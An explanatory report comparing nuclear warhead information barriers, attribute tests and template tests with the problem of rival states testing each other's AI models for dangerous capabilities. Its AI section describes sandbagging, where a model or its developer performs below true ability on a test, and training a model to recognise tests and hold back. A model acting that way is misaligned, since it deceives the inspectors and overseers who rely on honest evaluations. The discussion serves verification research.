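# Nuclear warhead information barriers as a model for testing AI capabilities

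## What a warhead inspector and an AI tester must each keep secret

Nuclear warhead verification means confirming that an object a state declares to be a warhead is one, without learning how it works. Any agreement to dismantle warheads under inspection would depend on this. The best-known solution is the information barrier, a set of equipment and procedures that takes in sensitive measurements and releases only an agreed, non-sensitive answer, usually yes or no. AI governance has a similar problem. Rival states that agreed to keep AI systems below some level of dangerous ability would want to test each other's systems, but neither would willingly let the other copy its systems or learn how its testers work. How much the warhead methods could help depends on how alike the two problems are.

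### Confirming a warhead that nobody may look at

Suppose a state has promised to dismantle some of its warheads. It presents a sealed container and declares that one of them is inside. This state is the host, and the party that checks its claim is the inspector. The inspector may not open the container but must rule out a hoax item, a fake that the host passes off as genuine. A successful hoax would let the host keep a warhead and still get credit for destroying it. Confirmation means establishing that the item is what the host declares it to be.

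A good fake warhead can be hard to spot from outside. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) used laboratory plates of highly enriched uranium to represent a real one and plates of depleted uranium, which cannot fuel a fission bomb, to represent a fake. The two metals look the same and weigh almost the same. Telling them apart requires a measurement sensitive to their isotopes, and such a measurement can also reveal facts about a warhead's design.

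The host has a security reason to keep some facts about its warheads secret. Kowitt and colleagues give two examples, a weapon's yield-to-mass ratio and the techniques for making it small. Such facts could help another state or a terrorist group build a weapon sooner. They could also let an adversary model the host's warheads more precisely, which might make the host lose confidence in its own deterrent.

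Warhead secrecy also has a legal reason. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, five states may keep nuclear weapons and the other members renounce them. Article I forbids the five to help any state without nuclear weapons to make them, and Article II forbids the other members to seek or receive such help. *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a working paper by the two governments on how a country without nuclear weapons might take part in verification, concludes that unrestricted access to warheads would breach these obligations as well as reveal national security secrets. Inspectors must therefore also avoid gaining information that would help anyone build a bomb. Because of these obligations, the two governments swapped roles in their own rehearsal. Norway played the state with nuclear weapons, Britain played the state without them, and the mock weapon held a cobalt-60 source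 instead of a real warhead's plutonium or uranium.

The legal reason applies to fewer cases than the security one. Article I's ban on assistance is meant to prevent new nuclear states, so it bears directly on a Norwegian inspector at a British plant. Russia already has the bomb, so the objection to a Russian inspector at an American plant is mostly about security.

A workable confirmation method must confirm genuine items, distinguish them from deliberate hoaxes, and avoid collecting sensitive information about the item being inspected. Kowitt and colleagues call these three requirements specificity, sensitivity and privacy. Both sides must also trust the equipment.

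Each demand is easy to meet on its own. A box whose green lamp is always on would accept every genuine warhead and leak nothing, but it would also pass every fake. A detailed radiograph would expose most fakes, but it would also reveal the warhead's design. In general, the more data the inspector collects, the harder it is to fool the measurement and to show that the data are harmless. Kowitt and colleagues see this as an obstacle to every method that records a full radiation spectrum, because a spectrum contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive.

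The inspector worries that the host has rigged the information barrier to report a pass, so the inspector must authenticate it, which means gaining confidence that it measures and reports accurately. The host worries that the inspector has hidden a memory chip or a transmitter in it, so the host must certify it, which means gaining confidence that it is safe and leaks nothing. Inspectors have to authenticate the equipment as well as confirm the warhead, because a barrier that hides the warhead from them also hides most signs that the barrier itself is faulty. Each party would feel safest with a barrier it had built alone, which is the arrangement the other would like least. The Princeton arms control researcher Alex Glaser called the authentication and certification of information barriers "extremely difficult" in *Monitoring Regimes & Technologies for All-Warhead Agreements*, a 2020 presentation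 to the US National Academy of Sciences.

### Why treaties counted missiles and bombers

No arms control treaty has yet tested these demands. US agreements with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, dealt mainly with weapons ready for use and the vehicles that carry them. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), under the early treaties each side watched the other's forces by satellite and presumably through spies. Under later ones the two sides also declared the numbers, types and locations of the weapons that the treaty limited, and each sent inspectors to check the other's declarations, mostly by simple measurement. Missile silos and bombers are large and visible from orbit, and inspectors can count them without learning anything about the warheads.

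Kowitt and colleagues give two reasons for this choice. Negotiators assumed delivery vehicles were a reliable proxy for a state's capacity to strike, since a warhead can't reach a distant target without a missile or aircraft to carry it. They also had no accepted way to verify the warheads directly without exposing their designs.

The proxy served fairly well. Baker finds no known major failure in the inspection systems of the INF Treaty, which banned intermediate-range missiles, or of START and New START, which limited long-range forces. The systems detected the few known attempts at serious violations, such as the development of a banned type of missile. This is a good record, though it would not include violations that nobody noticed. Weaker arrangements elsewhere did worse. International inspectors check that states without nuclear weapons do not build them. At first, they concentrated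 on the facilities those states declared, and they repeatedly missed undeclared ones.

The treaties did cover some warheads. New START, in force from 2011, capped each side's deployed strategic warheads at 1,550, and the last data exchanges under it put the two countries' combined total at 2,893, according to Kowitt and colleagues. But these totals covered only warheads ready for launch on long-range systems, and each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The treaty did not cover warheads in storage, short-range weapons or retired weapons. A warhead that technicians took off a missile therefore no longer counted, and no provision covered what happened to it afterwards.

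Glaser's presentation sets out what a treaty on all warheads could look like, in three steps of growing intrusiveness:

| Regime | What inspectors do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | Accept every item that the host declares to be a warhead; check only that other objects on the site are not warheads | The host can declare more warheads than it has |
| Limited access | Also follow declared items by serial numbers, tags and seals | Nobody confirms that the items are genuine |
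| Confirmation | Also measure the declared warheads themselves | Direct access raises security concerns, and the barrier is hard to certify and authenticate |

A host can exploit the weakness of the first regime by passing off scrap as warheads today and earning credit for destroying it later. Inspectors in an absence regime never measure a real warhead, so they can use simple radiation detectors without the information barrier that such a measurement would require.

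New START expired in February 2026, leaving no formal limits on American and Russian strategic arsenals, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* notes. The two countries still carry out some Cold War measures to reduce nuclear risk. In November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

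No state has yet verified another's warhead dismantlement under an arms control agreement. Glaser pointed out in 2020 that almost 90 percent of all nuclear weapons no longer existed and that their dismantlement remained unverified. No treaty since then has changed this, and Kowitt and colleagues still write of agreements requiring warhead dismantlement as something for the future. Proposals to use warhead verification as a model for AI therefore draw on laboratory work and exercises. The missile treaties have a good record, but they involved a different and easier verification task.

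### The same problem with an AI model

In a warhead inspection only the host has a secret to protect, but in an AI test the host must protect its model and the inspector must protect its testing methods.

The host's secret, the simpler of the two, is the model's weights. These are the learned numbers that largely make up a modern AI model and determine how it responds to what a user types. A developer produces them by running huge amounts of data through specialised chips, thousands of them for the largest models. The result is a file, and whoever copies it has the model. In this respect, a leak would harm the host more than the leak of a warhead design would. Baker notes that the hardest step in making a nuclear weapon is acquiring the uranium or plutonium, so a spy who steals a design still has most of the work ahead, while a spy who steals weights needs only enough chips to run the model.

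States might want to check an AI model to see whether it has reached a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers a rule or a red line. Baker describes, without endorsing, a rule that would require developers to stop training a large model if its skill at breaking into computer systems reached a certain level on some objective benchmark.

Rules on AI can also rely on a proxy, much as the missile treaties did. Baker focuses on training that needs thousands of specialised chips, and suggests that a rule might apply to any training run that uses more than a set amount of computing. Inspectors can locate and count the chips in a data centre. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so Baker adds that the limit would need regular updating. A chip count indicates the most a state could train, but not what a particular model can do.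 To check a rule about dangerous abilities, inspectors have to examine the model itself, a step that arms control never took with warheads.

A model's test results depend on how the tester examines it, whereas uranium emits the same radiation whoever holds the detector. A model may fail at a task when one tester asks, then succeed when another words the request differently, gives it software tools, lets it try fifty times or trains it a little further on similar tasks (fine-tuning). Using these and other methods to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation, and the meaning of a low score depends on how well it was done. If a skilled team works for weeks and cannot get a model to break into a test network, that is some evidence that the model lacks the ability, but a careless team that fails in an afternoon has learned very little.

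A model may also sandbag, which means performing below its true ability on a test. Either the developer or the model can cause this. Sandbagging is the closest AI equivalent of a hoax item, except that the host can present the same model it uses and still arrange for it to do badly.

An inspector from a rival state would have several reasons to hide its elicitation methods. Most directly, a host who knew the test in advance could train the model to fail it, or to recognise it and hold back. Tools and prompts that make a model much better at finding security flaws would also do the same for the host's other models, so handing them over would strengthen the rival whose strength the agreement was meant to limit. The test material may be secret too. A realistic test of cyber attack might use flaws in real software that the inspector's intelligence agencies have found and not disclosed, and questions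 about biological weapons could show how much the inspector's government knows.

Warhead inspectors mostly don't need to keep their test methods secret. Britain and Norway designed their measuring device together, and each built a copy. Kowitt and colleagues expect treaty negotiators to agree in advance which ranges of neutron energy the equipment will measure. A host could use that knowledge to plan a better hoax, so designers of warhead tests have to allow for it. But the host would still have to produce a physical object with the right nuclear properties, and in the best case for the inspector the cheapest such object is a real warhead. A developer that knows the questions in an AI test has an easier job, because it can train the model not to show a dangerous ability that it still has. Baker's "objective benchmark" has this problem. A fixed test that both sides have read and agreed on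 is the natural counterpart of the jointly designed device, but it is also the kind of test a developer could most easily prepare for.

Baker discusses the host's secrecy. AI chip users may oppose verification for fear of exposing their data and software to spies and saboteurs, and Baker expects inspection methods that preserve privacy to answer most of that fear. He points out that states have accepted disclosure before, when the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. This precedent is encouraging for the host but less so for an inspector who fears losing a method, because a test's result can become worthless once the host knows how the test works, whereas disclosing a base's location doesn't change the missiles there.

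Protecting secrets during testing is difficult mainly between rivals. Companies that signed an accord with the White House have agreed to hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). A company and its auditor can protect each other's secrets by contract and, if that fails, in court, but two rival governments have no court that both would trust with such a case.

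As of early December 2026, no published agreement between rival states requires a test of this kind. The US–China dialogue announced in September provides for an exchange of views and a channel for reporting incidents, according to the official texts quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to also exchange best practices for testing models before release as part of the dialogue, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump announced on 20 November that he and President Xi Jinping had also agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate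 them.

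## The attributes and templates that warhead inspectors measure

An inspector who may not open a warhead's container can still measure the radiation that passes through its walls. Plutonium and uranium give off gamma rays as they decay. Gamma rays resemble X-rays but usually carry more energy. Each isotope (a variant of an element with its own atomic weight) emits gamma rays at its own set of energies. A detector that sorts the rays by energy produces a spectrum, a graph whose peaks identify the isotopes in the container.

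Researchers have developed two tests that use such measurements as evidence about a warhead. An attribute test checks whether the item has a few agreed properties, such as a minimum mass of plutonium. A template test checks whether the item's radiation matches that of a reference item that both sides accept as genuine. Both tests normally run behind an information barrier, so the inspector sees only whether the item passed.

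### What gamma rays and neutrons reveal

Weapons-grade plutonium is mostly plutonium-239, with a few percent of plutonium-240. Plutonium from civil power reactors usually contains much more plutonium-240, so inspectors can tell the two kinds apart by the ratio of these isotopes. Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, favour measuring this ratio at gamma-ray energies of around 640 kiloelectronvolts (keV). Plutonium-240 has a peak there at 642.4 keV, between plutonium-239 peaks at 640.0 and 645.9 keV. Because these energies are so close, a layer of metal weakens all the peaks by nearly the same proportion and barely changes their ratio. The peaks also overlap with each other and with one from americium-241, which builds up as plutonium ages. The measurement therefore needs a high-purity germanium detector, which can distinguish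 very similar energies, and software to work out how much each isotope contributes.

Lower-energy gamma rays are much easier to block. According to Göttsche and Kirchner, 0.3 millimetres of lead absorbs half the gamma rays at 150 keV, but absorbing half at 600 keV takes 5.2 millimetres. One container that could hold warhead components has a lead layer 16 millimetres thick. By these figures, it would let through about an eighth of the gamma rays at 600 keV and practically none at 150 keV.

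Gamma rays are a poor guide to mass because plutonium absorbs its own radiation. At 600 keV, 2.4 millimetres of plutonium metal absorbs half the gamma rays passing through it, so most of those that reach the detector come from near the surface. Neutrons escape from deeper inside. Some plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously, and each one that splits usually releases several neutrons at almost the same moment. A neutron multiplicity counter records how often neutrons arrive in such groups, and software uses the result to estimate the amount of plutonium-240. Combining that amount with the isotope ratio gives the total mass of plutonium, so an error in the ratio also causes an error in the mass.

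Early attribute research dealt only with plutonium. Uranium is harder to measure. The main gamma ray from uranium-235 has an energy of only 186 keV, so a little shielding hides it, and uranium emits few neutrons of its own. Inspectors may have to fire neutrons at the item and count the neutrons released by the atoms that split. Göttsche and Kirchner note that this method may need calibration on samples resembling the warhead, which inspectors are not allowed to have.

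### How an attribute test works

The two sides first choose properties that every declared warhead should have and few other objects share. They then negotiate a threshold for each property, so the host doesn't have to reveal the true value. For the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239, the usual threshold is 0.1. Shea explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that an item passes if it contains at least ten times as much plutonium-239 as plutonium-240, which is true of the plutonium in both American and Russian weapons.

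A mass threshold is harder to choose. One American system used 500 grams because the United States had already declassified the statement that all its plutonium pits, the cores of its warheads, contain at least that much. Göttsche and Kirchner suggest that a low figure might also allow for undeclared shielding, which lowers the measured mass. But a low threshold makes cheating easier. Yan and Glaser point out in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that the United States has also published 4 kilograms as an amount hypothetically sufficient for one nuclear explosive. A host could cut 4 kilograms of plutonium into seven lumps of about 570 grams, each of which would pass a 500-gram test. Göttsche and Kirchner warn that an attribute test loses its relevance if the thresholds are too far from the real values.

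Once the two sides have agreed on thresholds, the equipment measures the item, compares each result with its threshold and lights a green or a red lamp. It also has to allow for measurement error. Suppose the threshold for the isotope ratio is 0.1 and all the other numbers are invented. The detector records 1,800 gamma rays in a plutonium-240 peak and 10,000 in a plutonium-239 peak. Each plutonium-240 atom produces three times as many counts in its peak as each plutonium-239 atom does in its own. The ratio of atoms is therefore:

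1,800 ÷ (3 × 10,000) = 0.060

Radioactive decay is random, so a second measurement would give slightly different counts. The typical error in a count is about its square root, which is 42 (2.4 percent) for a count of 1,800 and 100 (1 percent) for a count of 10,000. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the measured ratio of 0.060 has an error of about 2.6 percent, or 0.0015. Suppose the two sides agree that an item passes only if its ratio plus three times the error is under the threshold. The sum is about 0.065, so the lamp turns green.

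Suppose the same item sits in a thicker container that lets only one gamma ray in a hundred through. The detector records 18 counts in one peak and 100 in the other. The ratio is still 0.060, but the error is ten times as large, at 0.015. The ratio plus three times the error is now 0.106, so the lamp turns red even though the item is genuine. Measuring for four times as long would halve the error and bring the sum down to 0.083, which passes. The inspector sees only the lamp and cannot tell this failure from a hoax. A real analysis would also have to include errors from separating the overlapping peaks.

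### The Trilateral Initiative

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear plants, tried to put attribute tests into practice between 1996 and 2002 in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. The two countries had more plutonium and highly enriched uranium than their weapons programmes needed, and they wanted the IAEA to confirm that the surplus never went back into weapons. Existing arrangements could not do this, according to Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the Initiative. The United States had placed 10 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 2 tonnes of plutonium under IAEA monitoring in 1993, but it could withdraw them at any time. The IAEA's usual instruments would also have revealed weapons secrets if the material still had its original shape and composition.

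Under the most demanding options the Initiative's working group considered, inspectors would have confirmed that items were warheads or warhead parts of particular models, or followed warheads from the moment technicians removed them from missiles. The group instead decided that the IAEA would accept material in classified forms without trying to establish that it came from a warhead. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo report in *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* that the group thought the more ambitious options carried too great a security and proliferation risk.

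This choice suited attribute tests well. A lump of plutonium can pass such a test without being a warhead, which is a problem when inspectors need to confirm a warhead. The Trilateral Initiative only needed to know that the material was weapons-grade plutonium and that there was enough of it, so any lump that genuinely met both conditions was what the host had promised to give up.

The working group first looked for a measurement that could not reveal anything classified, however closely inspectors examined the data. It found none, so it settled on attributes measured behind an information barrier. The IAEA would check whether plutonium was present, whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1 and whether its mass was above a minimum. The parties planned to set a separate minimum for each storage site, but had not yet done so when *Attribute Verification Systems with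 Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) described the system in late 2001.

Langner and colleagues also describe a calibration problem. Inspectors normally calibrate an instrument on samples they have verified independently, ideally from the stock they intend to inspect. Because this stock was classified, they could use only unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the real items. The group therefore had to choose measurements that would still be accurate after calibration on unrepresentative samples.

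The group also had to decide how many containers to measure. It assumed that a loss of about 1 percent of the stored material could matter strategically, though the parties never formally adopted that figure. If 1 percent of the containers in a very large store were bad, inspectors would have to measure about 300 at random to have a 95 percent chance of finding a bad one.

American experts demonstrated a prototype at Los Alamos, a US weapons laboratory, in June 1999. In August 2000, they showed a Russian delegation a second system, which measured a real weapon component behind its barrier. It tested six attributes: the Initiative's three, the plutonium's age, the absence of oxide (a pit is made of metal) and the symmetry of the item's neutron emissions. The 2000 demonstration took place outside the Initiative but involved many of the same people. Russian scientists then began to design a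 system called AVNG for a storage site at Mayak in Russia.

By November 2001, according to Shea, the United States and Russia were close to settling a model agreement that states could sign with the IAEA. The new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested in it than their predecessors, and in September 2002 they declared the work complete and ended it. Cliff and colleagues add that the United States wanted to submit whole plutonium pits, while Russia wanted to melt its pits into two-kilogram balls first. Russia's representative at the IAEA asked Moscow for permission to negotiate an agreement but did not get it. A separate agreement in 2000 on disposing of surplus plutonium had also taken up some political attention.

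The working group's final report found "no technical problem" that would prevent the IAEA from carrying out such a mission. This was somewhat generous, because the AVNG was unfinished and the parties had not agreed how the IAEA would authenticate the equipment or what would happen if an item failed. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) adds that they never agreed on an official cost estimate, though one unofficial figure was $10 million a year. The IAEA's director general told its members in 2002 that the methods could verify any form of fissile material, but the working group had claimed this only for plutonium, and Cliff and colleagues note that the group did no particular work on uranium. Still, the main obstacle was political, because the governments stopped the project before these questions could determine its outcome.

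American and Russian scientists continued work on the AVNG under another bilateral agreement. The system used thresholds of 2 kilograms for mass and 0.1 for the isotope ratio. Livke, Hauck and colleagues describe in *Reference Material Manufacture and Certification for the AVNG* how the Russian side made plutonium samples above and below these thresholds, so that the system could be tested on items that should pass and items that should fail. In June 2009, the scientists demonstrated it to an American and Russian audience in Sarov, Russia. Yan and Glaser report that by then Russia had decided to store only plutonium in unclassified forms at Mayak, so an information barrier was no longer needed there. The decision also left inspectors with no way to tell whether the stored material had come from warheads.

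Yan and Glaser and Göttsche and Kirchner describe several other attribute systems. The main ones, with the AVNG for comparison, are:

| System | Builder | Attributes tested |
|---|---|---|
| TRADS (1999) | Sandia National Laboratories, US | Plutonium isotope ratio and mass |
| AMS/IB (2000) | Three US laboratories | Presence, isotope ratio, mass and age of plutonium; absence of oxide; symmetry |
| AVNG (demonstrated 2009) | Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov, with US support | Presence, isotope ratio and mass of plutonium |
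| NG-AMS (2005–2008) | US | Isotope ratio, mass and age of plutonium |
| 3G-AMS (successor to NG-AMS) | US | Presence, isotope ratio and mass of plutonium; presence, enrichment and mass of uranium; mass of high explosive |
| Chinese system (2011) | Institute of Nuclear Physics and Chemistry | The same six plutonium attributes as AMS/IB |

None of them entered service under a treaty. Sandia built TRADS for START III, a planned successor to the START missile treaty, but the two countries never concluded START III, and no agreement existed for the later systems either. TRADS used a single germanium detector and no neutron counter, which made it portable. But it could only estimate a minimum mass from gamma rays, and Seager (2007) acknowledges in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* that the TRADS threshold might have to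 be considerably lower than the true mass.

### How a template test works

A template test records the radiation from a reference item and later checks whether other items give off the same radiation, so it needs no agreed figures for mass or isotope ratio. Since 1994, staff at Pantex, the Texas plant where the United States assembles and dismantles warheads, have compared the gamma rays from stored pits with templates to confirm that each container holds the expected type of pit. The United States owns both the warheads and the templates, so it has no rival to convince.

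*Template Measurement Approach* (Tewell, 2014) describes demonstrations of three template systems at Pantex. One used a sodium iodide detector, which separates energies only coarsely, another used a germanium detector, and the third measured how neutrons and gamma rays arrived together. All three could clearly distinguish different types of weapons and components, but telling apart two warheads of the same type was very difficult. Inspectors can therefore use a template to confirm that an item is of the declared type, but they still need tags and seals to identify the individual warhead.

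Uranium is again a problem, because its natural radiation may be too weak for a useful template. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has worked since 1984 on a system that can fire neutrons into the item and measure the response. In a blind experiment, the system correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components, but Yan and Glaser found no sign that anyone had combined it with an information barrier.

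The best-known template system is the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), which Sandia developed in 2000 and 2001. It uses a sodium iodide detector and reduces the whole gamma-ray spectrum to 16 numbers, each the total count in one energy band. (Sandia's 2001 paper gives 17 bands, but the 2007 list merges two of them.) Using so few numbers makes the system less sensitive to small shifts in the detector's energy scale.

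Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, set out the procedure. The operator first measures the background radiation and calibrates the detector on a small thorium source. The system then measures the reference item, subtracts the background and stores the result with a digital signature, which would expose any later change to the file. To check another item, the system measures it in the same way and calculates a score called the reduced chi-square, which is roughly:

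χ² = (1/n) × Σ (mᵢ − tᵢ)² / σᵢ²

Here n is the number of energy bands compared, mᵢ and tᵢ are the item's and the template's counts in band i, and σᵢ is the expected difference between two genuine items in that band. A score of about 1 means the item differs from the template about as much as genuine items usually do. TRIS accepts scores below 4, so it tolerates differences typically up to twice as large as expected.

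The expected differences vary between bands. In Seager's list, the band containing the uranium-235 peak has a tolerance of 1 percent, because two warheads of the same type should have almost the same enrichment. The band containing a peak from americium-241 has a tolerance of 20 percent, because the amount of americium depends on the plutonium's age. TRIS ignores two bands, one because it contains a peak that varies between batches of plutonium and the other because it is too sensitive to calibration errors.

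The tolerances affect how well TRIS detects fakes. If counting errors are negligible and the system averages over its 14 bands, a difference confined to one of the strictest bands would have to reach about 7.5 percent before the item failed. A fake that was slightly wrong in only one respect might therefore pass. Replacing highly enriched uranium with depleted uranium would cause a far larger difference in the uranium-235 band, if enough of the radiation escaped the container.

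Sandia completed a second generation of the system in 2011. *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)* (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024) describes Sandia's third, which was redesigned partly to make the electronics easier to inspect. No treaty has used any generation of the system.

### Where the reference item comes from

A template is reliable only if the item used to make it is genuine. If the host supplies a hoax as the reference item, every later hoax of the same design will match the template, and repeating the measurement will not reveal the deception. Yan and Glaser call this the most fundamental challenge for the template approach.

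They suggest that the inspector could choose the reference item, which they call the "golden warhead", at random from the warheads the host has declared, such as those on deployed missiles. A state relies on these weapons for deterrence, so it has a strong reason to keep them genuine, and it can't know which one the inspector will choose. If 10 of the host's 200 deployed warheads of one type are fakes, an inspector who picks one at random has a 5 percent chance of choosing a fake. If the inspector picks three and checks that they match, the chance that all three are fakes falls to about 1 in 11,000. Even if the host gave up half of this force by replacing 100 of the warheads with fakes, three random picks would all be fakes only about 12 percent of the time.

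The weak point is that the host could swap the warhead after it is chosen. Technicians have to take it off the missile and move it to a place where the equipment can measure it, and the inspector may not look at it on the way. Preventing a swap takes an unbroken chain of custody, with seals, tags and escorts, that starts at a working military base. A 1996–97 US Department of Energy study, summarised by Cliff and colleagues, similarly found that it is very difficult to determine whether an item arriving for dismantlement is a genuine warhead, and that doing so may require tracking the item from the site where the military had deployed or stored it.

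Random choice also requires enough deployed warheads of the right type. A state is likely to dismantle old warheads first, and some of these may no longer be on any missile. The inspector would then have to pick from a storage site, where the argument against fakes is much weaker because the host's deterrent doesn't depend on every item being real.

Tewell also mentions using attribute measurements to help establish the template. A candidate reference item would fail if it contained no plutonium or plutonium of the wrong grade. But a hoax made with enough plutonium of the right grade would pass, and it would then become the standard for every later inspection.

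The inspector can't settle the question by examining the stored template, because it is secret. In TRIS, the digital signature covers the whole file, so the host can't release part of it and prove that the part is authentic. *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes storing the template on punched cards instead. The cards encode the 16 numbers, and published masks can expose chosen features of the template, such as the total count in one energy band, while hiding the rest. If the host agreed to expose the band with the main uranium-235 peak, the inspector could check that the reference item had a plausible amount of radiation there. The host could expose more bands later as trust grew.

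*Punched-Out!!* (Barak, Glaser and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with a template made from measurements of a solid 4.5-kilogram plutonium ball. The proposal reduces the reference-item problem without removing it. A few exposed bands can rule out some fakes, but a carefully made hoax could have the right counts in those bands too. The host must also be sure that each number it reveals is harmless, which brings back some of the negotiation over sensitive values that templates were supposed to avoid.

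### Choosing between attributes and templates

Supporters of attribute tests emphasise that the two sides have to take little on trust at the start. An attribute test needs no reference item and no secret file, and inspectors can check the equipment with unclassified plutonium. The test also works on a mixed collection of items. Shea accepts that attribute tests gave the IAEA far less information than its routine plutonium inspections did, but reports that the parties judged the tests sufficient for the Initiative's purpose.

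Templates test an item much more closely than attributes do, and the host does not have to negotiate a published limit for each property. Seager and colleagues present TRIS as a way to confirm warheads and components without displaying any classified data, and American experience at Pantex suggests that matching spectra is practical as a routine procedure. Yan and Glaser report a broad consensus that templates suit a treaty covering many items of the same type, while attributes are better for different types with similar features.

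Yan and Glaser also say that experts generally consider templates harder to cheat. This makes sense if the reference item is genuine, because a hoax must match more than a dozen numbers at once, rather than clear the few low thresholds of an attribute test. But if a template uses only gamma rays, a host might be able to fake the inside of an item as long as its outer layers were right. Plutonium absorbs its own radiation, so metal more than about a centimetre below the surface barely affects the spectrum at 600 keV. The attribute systems that count neutrons are better at detecting missing plutonium, so using attributes to complement templates, as Yan and Glaser suggest, has a technical advantage as well as a political one.

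Attributes are better than templates for secrecy. An attribute system can erase its measurements as soon as it reports its result. A template contains information about a real warhead and has to be kept for as long as the treaty requires it, perhaps for decades. The host will want to prevent the inspector from reading it, and the inspector will want to be sure that the host hasn't replaced it.

Both methods can reject genuine warheads. Attribute tests are most likely to do so when shielding hides the radiation or the threshold is close to the true value. Template tests can reject genuine warheads because of a different container, an older batch of plutonium or a change in the detector. Engineers can widen the tolerances to prevent these errors, but this also makes it easier for hoaxes to pass. Tewell points out that finding the right tolerance requires measurements of many items, both of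 the same type and of different types. Even a system that wrongly rejected only 1 percent of genuine items would produce about five false alarms in an inspection of 500 warheads.

The two sides would need a way to resolve failed measurements. Looking at the data would be the easiest way to find out why an item had failed, but the information barrier prevents that. They could repeat the measurement or move the item to another container, but a host presenting a fake would also ask for another try. Tewell lists how to resolve failures as an unsolved problem for templates, and also asks whether the host should have to demonstrate a true negative by letting the inspector see the equipment reject an item that really is different.

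## How an information barrier works and why both sides must trust it

Britain and Norway have worked on an information barrier since 2007 and have published its algorithm, so outsiders can follow a measurement through it step by step. Hoibraten (2011) describes the prototype as a gamma-ray detector and a control unit, which holds the electronics and software and shows a green or red light. The barrier tests whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 in an item is above an agreed threshold. The previous section used the inverse ratio, so an item at 0.060 there would be at about 16.7 here, and a threshold of 0.1 would become 10.

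### From the detector to the lamp

The host's staff place the detector next to the sealed container while an inspector watches. Each gamma ray the detector absorbs produces an electrical pulse whose size depends on the ray's energy. The electronics measure each pulse and add one to the count for that energy. Over time, the counts build up into a spectrum.

The host must hide this spectrum. *Verification of Nuclear Weapon Dismantlement* (Anderson, Beach and colleagues, 2012), a report for the British Pugwash Group, a network of scientists concerned with arms control, reviews Britain's research programme. It explains that a detailed spectrum taken a metre or two from a warhead would reveal a lot about the isotopes and geometry of its fissile material. By moving the detector around, an inspector could also work out the type and thickness of the other materials. FFI, the Norwegian Defence Research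 Establishment, concluded that gamma rays from a bare pit would give a good estimate of the outer radius of a plutonium shell, and that adding neutron counts might also give its thickness.

Showing the inspector only part of the spectrum would not solve the problem. The region between 630 and 670 keV contains all the information about plutonium isotopes, so it is the part an inspector would most want to see and the host would most need to hide. Anderson and colleagues report the view at the Atomic Weapons Establishment (AWE), Britain's nuclear weapons laboratory: "If it's useful, it's too sensitive to give away." Condensing the data does not help much either. Glaser and colleagues reduced the spectrum of a plutonium ball to 12 numbers and noted that people would normally consider even those highly sensitive if they came from a warhead.

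The spectrum therefore stays inside the control unit. The software estimates how many counts came from background radiation, separates the overlapping plutonium peaks by fitting curves to them, and calculates the isotope ratio from the peak sizes. It then compares the ratio with the threshold and turns on one of the two lights, reducing a measurement that may have contained thousands of numbers to a single yes or no.

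The last step is to erase the spectrum. Otherwise, anyone who later opened the box could read it, including an inspector who took the equipment away to check it. Erasure is hard to prove. Kowitt and colleagues point out that a digital system typically holds sensitive data in its memory, storage and firmware (the software built into a device), and that nobody can check these by eye.

Information could also escape while the software is processing it. Anderson and colleagues reproduce a design from 2000 by J. K. Wolford and G. K. White, meant to block several routes at once. Opaque, electrically grounded enclosures stop the electronics from giving off telltale radio signals. A tungsten iris in front of the detector opens and closes to keep the measurement efficient. Because nobody outside knows the iris's width, the inspector can't use the counting rate to estimate the source's strength. A "security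 watchdog" circuit reacts if somebody opens the case, and the result travels to a simple display through a one-way link such as an optical fibre.

### What Britain and Norway built and tested

The two countries wanted a simple device that people could carry into a weapons plant, so they chose a light, battery-powered, modular system. They built the electronics from standard commercial parts. According to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*, they began with cobalt-60, the substitute they used in their mock weapon, which let the joint team discuss every technical problem freely.

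The first field test took place in June 2009, during a mock dismantlement in Norway. *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012), by NORSAR, one of the Norwegian institutes involved, reports that inspectors used the barrier four times and that it confirmed the "plutonium" each time. The material was actually cobalt, so the exercise tested whether inspectors could use the barrier during a dismantlement. The barrier did not yet have to measure plutonium isotopes, which is harder. The participants also only pretended to authenticate and certify the equipment.

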